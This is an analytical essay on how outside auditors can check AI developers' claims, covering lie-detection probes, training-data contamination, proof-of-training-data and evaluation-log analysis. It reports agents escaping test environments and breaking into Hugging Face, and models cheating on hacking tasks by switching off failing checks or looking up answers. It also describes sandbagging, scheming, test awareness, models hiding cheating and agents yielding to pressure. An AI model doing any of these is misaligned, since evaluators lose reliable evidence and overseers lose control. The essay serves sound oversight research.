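On average, a probe given one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe given thirty times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. More data could therefore replace most, but not quite all, of the benefit of access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so most of the benefit came from fairly little access. Results differed widely between models. Using only the reply text, probes reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, deeper layers kept helping, and enough data could make up for missing access.

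These results are for the kind of lies the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful intent. When models lied under similar pressure by choosing a different answer from their usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More data often made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse, and more access also made it worse for some kinds. The probes had probably learned details specific to the training examples, such as traces of the instruction to deceive.

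The lower figure is more relevant to a sandbagging audit. An auditor can't have thousands of labelled examples of how a new model underperforms, because the audit is meant to find out whether it does.

When lies are rare, even a probe with a high AUROC can give an auditor mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and flags 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it will flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so about 15% of its warnings will be correct.

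### A copy of the weights, or an interface?

An auditor could run all these tests without taking away a copy of the weights, if the developer offered a flexible enough interface. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts techniques by the access they need, and lists fine-tuning tests and gradient analysis as needing less than full white-box access. The interface would have to support different operations for each technique.

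| Tool | What the interface must allow |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training on the auditor's examples and querying the result |
| Linear probes | Reading activations at chosen layers |
| Gradient-guided prompts | Computing gradients for a chosen answer |
| Noise and other tampering | Changing weights or activations before a run |
| Tests of evaluation awareness | Editing the written reasoning, or suppressing activations linked to being tested |

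AI companies already have some of these tools internally. Anthropic suppressed activations linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from deeper access, argues that developers should let outsiders do the same.

An auditor needs a copy of the weights when they can't rely on the developer to run the test honestly or keep it available. If the auditor has only an interface, the developer could answer queries from a different model. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, a probe with access to every hidden layer still missed many of the false responses. An auditor with a copy of the correct weights could run the same query and compare the answers. They could also repeat the test years later or try a technique the interface's designers hadn't anticipated. But a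 copy creates a risk of theft, and the auditor would still have to establish that it matches the model the developer uses.

Evaluators measuring what a model can do gain less from a copy of its weights than from permission to train it. AISI's blue team had copies of all five models throughout the game but identified Cedar only after the rules allowed fine-tuning, which the team could have done through an interface.

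## What do training records add?

Fine-tuning can bring out what a model is able to do, but it can't show whether the model saw the test questions during training or how much computing the training took, so the records needed depend on the claim being checked. In the hidden-objective game, the three teams that succeeded had the training data as well as the weights.

| Claim | Record | What an outsider would look for |
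|---|---|---|
| The model had never seen the test | Training data | Copies of the questions |
| The developer left a subject out | Training data | Documents on that subject |
| The score reflects a general skill | Training tasks and reward signals | Exercises in the benchmark's format |
| The tested version is typical | Series of checkpoints | Scores of neighbouring checkpoints |
| Training took a stated amount of computing | Computing records | Chip-hours, including those for failed runs |

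Leaving a subject out of the training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't answer questions about it. A search of the data could confirm that a developer removed every virology paper, but the model might still infer some virology from general biology.

### Searching the corpus for test questions

A contamination check usually starts by matching word sequences. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes such a check for an open training corpus. The software converts the benchmark to lower case, drops common words such as "the" and lists every sequence of 13 consecutive tokens. It discards boilerplate, such as exam instructions, and any sequence that also appears in the benchmark's practice questions. Then it scans the training documents for the remaining sequences.

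*Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses stretches of 50 characters and calculates how much of each question appears in the corpus:

η = stretches found in the corpus / all stretches in the question.

If a question has 40 stretches and the corpus contains 34 of them, η is 85%. Questions at 80% or above count as dirty, those below 20% as clean and the rest as suspicious. For question-and-answer tests, the check covers only the questions, because a short answer such as a number could appear anywhere. So a dirty question may have appeared in training without its answer.

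The next step is to compare scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 dirty questions and 400 clean ones, and a model gets 80% of the dirty ones and 60% of the clean ones right. Its overall score is 64%, and if memorisation explains the whole gap, contamination added 4 points. But widely copied questions may be easier. If a model that never saw any of the questions scores 70% on the dirty ones and 55% on the clean ones, then 15 points of the first model's 20-point gap probably reflect easier questions. The other 5 would add only 1 point to its overall score, and with just 100 dirty questions they could be due to chance.

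A low match rate between training data and benchmarks can be misleading. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, reports a scan of the models' training data for runs of eight tokens from 208 benchmarks. The highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, in a collection of worked reasoning examples. In a collection of ten million documents, that rate would mean 2,600 documents with matches, enough to cover a 500-question test five times. The developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so anyone who uses one of the other 190 has to allow for the possibility that some of its questions were in the training data.

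### What rewording does to the check

Matching sequences of words can't find a question that someone has paraphrased or translated. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much this matters for Olmo 3, whose training data are public. They looked for semantic duplicates, training items that are worded differently from a test question but would still teach a model to solve it. They converted 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A language model then judged the closest matches. The search covered the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the pretraining data.

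Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Matching 13-token sequences would have removed only 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. All the methods the team tried, including some that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, together removed 11% and 0.6%, respectively.

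The MBPP result is less alarming than it looks. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will include such a function. A model that learned it from the collection can still flatten lists. The model's MBPP score is misleading only if taken as evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half. The team estimated that such duplicates naturally make up 4 in 10,000 training items. Even at that rate, accuracy on the unpractised half rose by 10 to 11 points. Olmo's score on a related test stayed flat, though it was close to chance anyway.

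These results make the comparison between dirty and clean questions less reliable. If practice raises both scores by 20 points, the gap between them doesn't change and the benchmark looks uncontaminated. On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on those puzzles and 6.5 on the others, so the comparison would reveal only 5 points of the gain.

A more direct check is to train the model twice, with and without the suspect documents. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated into 36 languages, reports that removing the flagged documents made no measurable difference in such a comparison. This check takes a lot of computing, and the run without the suspect documents still includes any duplicates the search missed.

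The MuSR experiment also shows why an outsider might want to see the training tasks and rewards. A developer can generate thousands of new puzzles in a benchmark's format without copying any of its questions, so a search for copies will find nothing. An outsider who can read the list of training tasks would notice the puzzles and could test the same skill in another format. In the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, most of the gains did not carry over to related benchmarks.

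### Checkpoints and computing records

A series of checkpoints can show when an ability appeared. If the score on one benchmark jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints while scores on similar tests stay flat, an outsider only has to inspect the training data used between those checkpoints. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes a similar approach for studying changes in a model's behaviour, partly because the developer would have to share only a small part of its data.

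Neighbouring checkpoints can also show that a score was lucky. If a developer publishes a score of 53.4% for one checkpoint, but those just before and after it score about 50%, the difference is probably luck. A drop in score can be informative too, because an ability that disappears late in training may be hidden rather than lost.

Computing records could help check Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An outsider could compare the records with the size of the model and its training data. For example, a model that applies a trillion weights to each of 30 trillion tokens needs about

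6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations,

so a log that shows only 10²⁶ must be incomplete.

Missing runs are harder to spot. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for 90 days, and its records account for 90% of their time. At the speed assumed earlier for Olmo 3, the unrecorded tenth amounts to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train Olmo 3 fifteen times. An outsider therefore needs records for the whole data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that individual chips could occasionally save signed snapshots of their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. Even with complete records, someone must decide what to count. A small model trained on a larger model's answers appears to need little compute if the total excludes the compute used for the larger model.

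### Proving which data a developer used

A dishonest developer could hand over false records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to catch this, called proof-of-training-data.

Before training, the developer computes a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the data changes. The hash determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data, so the developer can't choose them to support a false account of the training. The developer saves checkpoints during training, then gives them to the verifier with the data, code and settings.

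The verifier recomputes the starting weights and the data order from the hash. The next test relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on. For a passage d and a checkpoint W,

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d.

A model's average loss on unseen text might stay at 3.0 while its loss on one passage falls from 3.0 at checkpoint 6 to 2.8 at checkpoint 7, then rises to 2.9 at checkpoint 8. The drop suggests that the model trained on the passage just before checkpoint 7 and partly memorised it. If the training records place the passage elsewhere in the training order, the verifier has reason to be suspicious. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. With additional compute, the verifier can also retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the resulting weights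 are close to the saved ones. An exact match isn't possible because hardware introduces small variations.

Choi and colleagues used GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, to try several ways of cheating, and they discuss others that their method would probably miss. They also confirmed the memorisation effect on models with up to 1 billion weights.

| Cheating | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Inventing checkpoints between real ones | No sign that the model has just trained on the declared data |
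| Joining two training runs together | A jump in the weights and missing memories of earlier data |
| Skipping some of the declared data | Too many passages with no jump in memorisation |
| Adding a lot of undeclared data | Retraining the affected segment |
| Adding a little data to a few segments | Probably nothing |
| Making small edits to the weights | Probably nothing |

The memorisation test can't find added data because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Retraining exposed a developer who had added 5% outside data, about 25 million tokens, to one of the run's 18 segments. But a benchmark of 500 questions with 200 tokens each has 100,000 tokens, about 250 times fewer. Leaking those questions into the training data could inflate the benchmark score and easily go unnoticed.

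The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which is how o1 and o3 learned to reason at length. The model generates much of the data during training, so the developer can't hash it in advance.

### How far the proofs have come

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a fingerprint of the weights at every training update and replay a random 1% of the updates. They tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On two chips, the checks made the largest model take at most 19% longer to train. The method detects added data that the memorisation test misses. It can also check that a developer did not use a particular text, a problem that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had left to future research.

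Small leaks can still go undetected. If undeclared data affect k updates and only a replay can expose them, the chance of missing all k is 0.99ᵏ. This chance is 5% for 300 updates but 99% for one, and all 500 questions in the example would fit into a single update of the GPT-2 run. A developer who wanted the model to memorise the questions would probably have to repeat them, which would raise the chance of being caught.

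The method also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter it. Their speed measurements cover 100 million tokens on two chips, whereas Olmo 3 was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens with 1,024 chips.

Replays also require stored checkpoints. At 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint that contains everything needed to resume training the larger Olmo 3 model takes nearly 400 gigabytes. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of the checkpoints after each pass through the data, keeps a random selection for the verifier and deletes the rest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) saves fewer checkpoints and recomputes the missing ones, but the recomputed versions must match the originals exactly.

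Cryptography could spare the developer from showing the verifier any data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. But proving every training step is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a fairly small image model. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in the GPT-2 run would take about six months.

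Liang and colleagues therefore prove only the finished model's test score. The developer first commits to a set of weights. The auditor then chooses the test text, so the developer can't train on it, and the developer proves the score without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, though this tested the components rather than the whole system. The proof doesn't show what data the model trained on or how much computing it used.

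### Does testing the final checkpoint come too late?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final checkpoint test too late. Companies may use a model internally long before releasing it, and it could do serious harm in that time. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

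The article's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that OpenAI agents had broken in during a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. A test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Since OpenAI did not stop the evaluation despite these warning signs, an outsider would also have needed the authority to stop it.

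The timing argument applies more to some capability claims than others. An outsider needs only the released model to check that it can solve a problem. But a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous matters from the day staff start using the model. UK AISI similarly suggests testing at intervals, for example when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks.

Earlier checkpoints may also reveal things that are hard to detect in the final one. Apollo Research is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend and may conceal its capabilities. A scheming model can escape detection if it knows when to behave well and its reasoning is hard to understand. Earlier in training, it may still scheme clumsily or reason in ways that are easy to follow. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but thinks it likely, and it plans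 to assess earlier checkpoints itself.

It also recommends that developers share a record of their decisions during training. Suppose a developer notices worrying reasoning, adds examples of nicer reasoning, and repeats this ten times. Each fix may be sensible, but together they may teach the model to look harmless. Similarly, a developer who checks a benchmark after every change, and keeps only the changes that raise the score, will fit the training recipe to the benchmark. The score would then be too high even if the training data contained no test questions.

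The obstacles are considerable, though Apollo Research expects little delay because outsiders can work while training continues. The labour required may be a larger obstacle than delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that has four months at OpenAI for work that includes training.

Trade secrets about training methods are harder to protect than training data. Data are valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep them on its own computers and limit how much leaves. A training method may be short enough to state in a sentence, and an evaluator who learns it will still know it after the evaluation ends. Proof-of-training-data has the same weakness, since the verifier receives the data, code and weights.

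Personal data are another reason to keep records private. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) propose a compact record that lets outsiders check whether a particular example was in the training data without access to the data. But a record of exact text would not reveal reworded test questions.

No team could read a whole training corpus. One person reading nonstop at 330 tokens a minute would need about 33,000 years to finish Olmo 3's 5.7 trillion tokens. Software can search a corpus much faster. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight chips to compute embeddings for their 260 gigabytes of data. Embedding a corpus a hundred times larger would take less than 3% of the chip time used to train Olmo 3. Judging the matches would take more resources, and the searchers would still have to know what to look for.

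### What complete records leave open

After the Allen Institute published everything behind its Olmo 3 models, outsiders found an error in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles in the reinforcement learning data for the Instruct models, which don't reason at length. The institute had missed the copies when it screened the data by standard methods, and it has since corrected the error. This is strong evidence for giving outsiders access to training data. If a company with a closed model made the same mistake, outsiders could not search its data for the copies.

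The search didn't show how much the copies raised Olmo's score. The fine-tuning experiment gives a rough idea, but it didn't reproduce the original training. To measure the effect, someone would have to repeat the reinforcement learning without the copies and test the resulting model. Olmo's public code and checkpoints make this possible.

Complete records are less useful for showing that a model can't do something. Someone could search all of Olmo's training data, find no instructions for a particular attack on a computer network, and still not know whether the model could devise the attack itself.

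## What do evaluation logs show that scores hide?

An evaluation log can show how an agent reached its answer over hundreds of steps, whereas training data can show only whether the model had the chance to learn the answer beforehand. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) compares an agent that declines a web task with one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting it, and both score zero. Scores can also mislead about capability, because a pass may come from copying the answer and a failure from a crashed browser.

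### What a complete log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it starts, including the task, the rules, the tools and the conditions for stopping. They come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

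The execution record covers each step the agent took. It contains the model's reasoning, if the interface returns it, then the action, such as a command or a web search, and then the result or error message. The outputs are the final answer and the grading. Kirgis and colleagues want logs to include the grader's instructions and decision as well as the score, because graders make mistakes. For example, the grader for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, expected the answer "blue" and rejected "light blue" (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*).

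### Finding the transcripts worth reading

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They collected 2.5 billion tokens of logs, which would take one person more than 14 years of nonstop reading.

Auditors therefore start with a sample of transcripts, the records of single runs. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing some of them deliberately. A success after very few steps may mean that the agent found a shortcut. A failure near the step limit may mean that the tools didn't work properly. Transcripts from an agent that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones are also worth reading.

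Once auditors know what they are looking for, they can search the remaining logs automatically. To find refusals in their hacking tests, Dubois and colleagues first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so they rewrote its instructions. It was 99% accurate on 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled by hand. When the team reviewed the results, they also found that some of the tested models gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they widened their definition of refusal to include this.

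A human check has to cover some transcripts that the AI reader didn't flag. Otherwise it will catch false alarms but not missed cases.

An auditor can use the rule of three to estimate roughly how many transcripts to read. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a fault, and a human reader notices 80% of the faults. The reader will find a fault in 4% of transcripts. Since 3/0.04 = 75, finding none in 75 random transcripts rules out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. An AI reader that detects half the faults needs 3/0.025 = 120 transcripts for the same result. Mohl and colleagues recommend these two numbers as minimums.

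### Passes that are not solutions

In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs for cheating and had people check every successful case it reported. On Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges that Dubois and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-5 found answers or walkthroughs online in three successful runs, and o3 did so in one. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two after reading a newer version of the code that already contained the fix, and o4-mini passed five by methods such as switching off the failing check.

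Removing those five passes would lower o4-mini's score by only one percentage point. The effect may be larger on CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a particular software flaw. CAISI used only 15 of these tasks, and several had loopholes that more than one model exploited. For example, GPT-4o knocked a server offline by flooding it with random data, without using the flaw.

CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour of this kind. An auditor who read a random 75 of o3's 498 transcripts would have a 72% chance of missing both copied fixes.

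Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. In 2026 UK AISI gave five models hacking tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that attempts were detected in between 7.8% of runs, for Claude Mythos Preview, and 14.1%, for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). UK AISI calls these figures lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some cases. The figures include failed attempts, so they can't simply be subtracted from the scores.

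One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A score of zero would not have measured the model's ability to solve the task, and it would have hidden a more worrying ability.

Sometimes the benchmark or the scaffold reveals the answer. Mohl and colleagues describe a CORE-Bench task that required GPT-5.4 to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. The model read the labels in the source code without running the programs. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold supplied with TAU-bench, a test of customer service, included real test questions among its worked examples. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results.

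Whether a success supports a developer's claim can depend on how the agent achieved it. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that the method doesn't matter, which is right for some claims. If a developer claims that its agent can answer questions with the help of the internet, looking up the answer is a fair method. But a looked-up answer isn't fair evidence that the agent can find a security flaw that nobody has written about.

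Other cases are harder to classify. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data to break into a program. The human grader and both AI readers rated this as a potential violation rather than a clear one. A real attacker could have used the same key, but the pass is weak evidence that the model could break into a program whose key isn't public.

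### Failures that are not inability

Refusals can be hard to spot in the scores because the grader marks them as wrong. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a search of 6,390 transcripts for problems such as refusals and faulty tools. According to Mohl and colleagues, one model refused about 30% of its tasks by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers.

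Faulty tools and missing files are common in agent evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues found at least one such obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, though the obstacles didn't necessarily cause those failures. On two of the benchmarks, nearly every run included a failed tool call, including successful ones. An auditor who threw out every run with an error message would have almost none left, so someone has to judge whether a capable agent could have worked around the problem.

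Grading errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of agent tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict grading on CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

Their own study found much larger effects. They examined 13 models on the 50 airline tasks in TAU-bench, where an agent must help a simulated customer while following company policy. A model's main score was the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts. Using the logs, they found errors in 25 of the tasks, such as a wrong database entry or an official answer that broke the airline's own policy. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

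The average could double only if the models scored about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks. A score that low could mean that the tasks were broken or that they were very hard. Kirgis and colleagues started by looking for tasks that almost every model failed, which increases the risk of discarding hard tasks by mistake. But they checked each one by hand and later learned that another team had independently found many of the same faults, so the errors are probably real. Still, the 40% score covers only the remaining tasks, and repaired versions of the other 25 might be harder or easier than those.

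The transcripts also showed differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed it to break the rules. AISI makes the same point about agents that misreport their progress or take disruptive actions.

### Budgets, discarded runs and signs of being tested

A good log records why each run ended. If the software stopped an agent during promising work, the failure shows only that the agent needed more than its budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which hacking agents kept improving as their token budgets grew by orders of magnitude. So a cut-off run is reasonable evidence of what an attacker could do with the same budget, but weak evidence of what one could do with ten times as much.

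Discarded runs are harder to find, because the log of one run doesn't record the others. There can be good reasons to leave some out. Dubois and colleagues, for example, removed incomplete runs before they studied refusals. But if an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 10 crash and 50 succeed, its success rate is 50% with the crashes and 56% without them. If crashes are more likely on difficult tasks, the higher figure overstates how often the agent succeeds. An auditor needs a list of every run, including those the developer considered invalid.

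Logs may also contain text in which the model identifies the task as a test. Dubois and colleagues provide a search tool that finds such text and records whether it appears only in the model's reasoning. The test itself can contain clues that it is a test. In AgentHarm, which measures whether agents will carry out harmful requests, error messages revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed this only later.

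The number of transcripts that mention a test is a poor estimate of how often the model recognised one. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, usually recognised AISI's tests, but its transcripts rarely showed this.

### Rescoring an invented test

In an invented example, a developer reports that its agent passed 62 of 100 tasks. An auditor reads the logs and sees that the agent had found the answer online in 7 of the passes. Broken tools caused 9 of the 38 failures, and 5 were refusals. In the other 24, the agent attempted the task with working tools and failed.

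The agent has 55 genuine passes. If the auditor excludes refusals and runs with broken tools, 86 valid attempts remain, and the success rate is 64%. This is slightly higher than the developer's figure, even though the auditor rejected seven passes. The right rate to use depends on the claim being made about the agent.

| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepted this share of the agent's answers | 62/100 | 62% |
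| The agent solved at least this share without looking up the answer | 55/100 | 55% |
| A customer with working tools, who still gets refusals, can expect this success rate | 55/91 | 60% |
| The agent succeeds this often when the tools work and it doesn't refuse | 55/86 | 64% |
| The agent could have solved at most this share in this set-up | 76/100 | 76% |

Counting the seven lookups as failures, as the 64% figure does, may be unfair because the agent might have solved those tasks without help. Leaving them out gives 55/79, or 70%. The 64% figure is also reliable only if the tasks with broken tools and refusals were about as hard as the rest. If the agent refused only the most dangerous tasks, and those were also the hardest, 64% is too high.

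The last row is the most relevant to a claim that the agent is too weak to be dangerous. It adds the 7 lookups, 9 tool failures and 5 refusals to the 55 genuine passes, because the log doesn't show that the agent would have failed any of those 21 tasks. The 24 honest failures might also become successes with a better scaffold, so 76% is not a limit on what the model can do. The auditor could narrow the range by rerunning the 21 tasks with repaired tools, no internet access and a helpful-only model.

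Rescoring gives auditors a lot of freedom to reach the score they want, because they can find a reason to exclude most failures or most passes. It is safer to write down the rescoring rules before reading the transcripts and apply them to every model in a comparison.

### How far to trust an AI reader

Dubois and colleagues achieved their 99% accuracy on refusals, which are fairly easy to recognise. Mohl and colleagues tried four harder problems on agent benchmarks and had five people grade transcripts for comparison. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 as the AI reader, and its last column is calculated from the published figures.

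| Problem | Real cases it found | Sound transcripts it wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 16% | About 39% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 3% | About 38% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 14% | About 61% |
| A tool failed | 74% | 11% | About 17% |

One model was correct in about one in six of its warnings about tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse and found only 17% of the real tool failures. The two models often disagreed, and counting a flag from either one as a warning caught more cases but also raised more false alarms.

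The AI readers made many errors because they lacked context. CORE-Bench leaves out some software because installing it is part of the task, but the AI readers treated the missing software as a fault. They also flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript for access to hidden information, although finding such information is the point of the test. An auditor who knows how the benchmark works could correct many of these errors by giving the AI reader better instructions.

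The figures are uncertain. Real tool failures were so rare in the sample that GPT-5.4's true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The human graders could also see what the AI readers had flagged, which may have made them more likely to agree. People miss things in long transcripts, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real failures.

Even so, the AI readers led people to problems in CORE-Bench that, as far as Mohl and colleagues know, nobody had reported. The readers work well for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but it would be a mistake to subtract their raw count of faults from a score.

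Kirgis and colleagues discuss the worry that if AI is used to read logs, someone must then evaluate the AI reader. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is easier than carrying out a long task. That seems right for refusals, but the tool-failure results show that the search can still be too hard for AI readers. Some of these researchers build log-reading software, so they have an interest in its wider use.

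### What a log can leave out

Some faults don't appear in transcripts. Mohl and colleagues note that AI readers can't find a bug in the scoring code if the log contains only the agent's work. To find such a bug, an auditor would have to read the code or grade some answers independently.

The written reasoning may also be incomplete. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing, and did not reliably admit it when asked. Kirgis and colleagues cite an opposite case, in which o3 considered underperforming on a capability test and then answered honestly. Commands and search queries are better evidence than reasoning because the log records an action, such as downloading the answer, whatever the model wrote about it.

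A dishonest developer could delete the download from the transcript. In "Safety Cases We Can Check Together" (August 2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argues that outsiders cannot confirm that a transcript is complete. Inspect's record of changed scores helps only if the developer makes the changes with Inspect's editing function. Cryptographic commitments can make later tampering visible, but a developer could still leave out a run from the start.

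Computing records offer a partial check on whether the transcripts are complete, as they do for training runs. Suppose a developer hands over 400 transcripts averaging 2 million tokens each, or 800 million in total. If its servers processed 4 billion tokens for the evaluation, four-fifths of those tokens are missing from the transcripts. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as practice runs, but the auditor knows to ask for one. A few missing runs would be much harder to detect.

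An outsider with access to the model can also repeat some of the runs. Reruns could expose an invented success rate, but they could not reveal that a developer had deleted embarrassing details from otherwise genuine logs.

### What developers are asked to publish

Reporting standards call for much less than full logs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed with advice from 23 experts, sets out 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. The required details include the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the scores of human experts, and one example question with a sample answer. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

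These details can change how a reader interprets a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both o1 and o3. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question. When the test's creators ran a harder version that required selecting every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Even without transcripts, a reader who knew about the easier format would have had reason to suspect that it hid an improvement.

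Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all predate it. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a result that would have proved its conclusions wrong. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

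*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes cards that focus more on the people doing the testing. A card states who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

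| Question | STREAM | Audit card | Full logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the testers prompt the model? | Description | Description | Exact prompts |
| Did the agent look up answers? | Not required | Not required | Visible in its tool calls |
| How well do human experts do? | Yes, or a reason for leaving it out | Not required | No |
| Who paid the evaluators? | Not required | Yes | No |
| Are any runs missing? | Number of runs, as reported | Not required | Hard to tell |

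STREAM and audit cards take little enough work to apply to every report, and they supply information that no transcript contains. But an honest developer could follow both and still publish the 62% from the invented example, because neither requires checking for copied answers or broken tools.

Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs by default, with restricted access where necessary. Public logs could leak test questions into future training data, and they may contain trade secrets or personal information. A less burdensome option would be for the developer to publish a list of all its runs and let an outside evaluator choose 120 transcripts at random. If the developer chose the transcripts, it could leave out the runs with copied answers.

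## How can access be given without giving the model away?

Even an honest developer has reasons to keep outsiders away from its transcripts, training records and weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the whole training run and may need only a few training examples to remove the model's refusals. Access can also reveal how a developer built a model, let the wrong people obtain an unrestricted version, or pass one company's methods to another. Several arrangements reduce these risks, and they differ mainly in whom the developer and the auditor have to trust.

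### What a developer could lose

A company that gives researchers a copy of its model's weights cannot take them back if they leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recall that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. The full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models using large numbers of automated queries. Giving an evaluator even black-box access therefore carries some risk, especially if the developer lifts its usual limits on queries.

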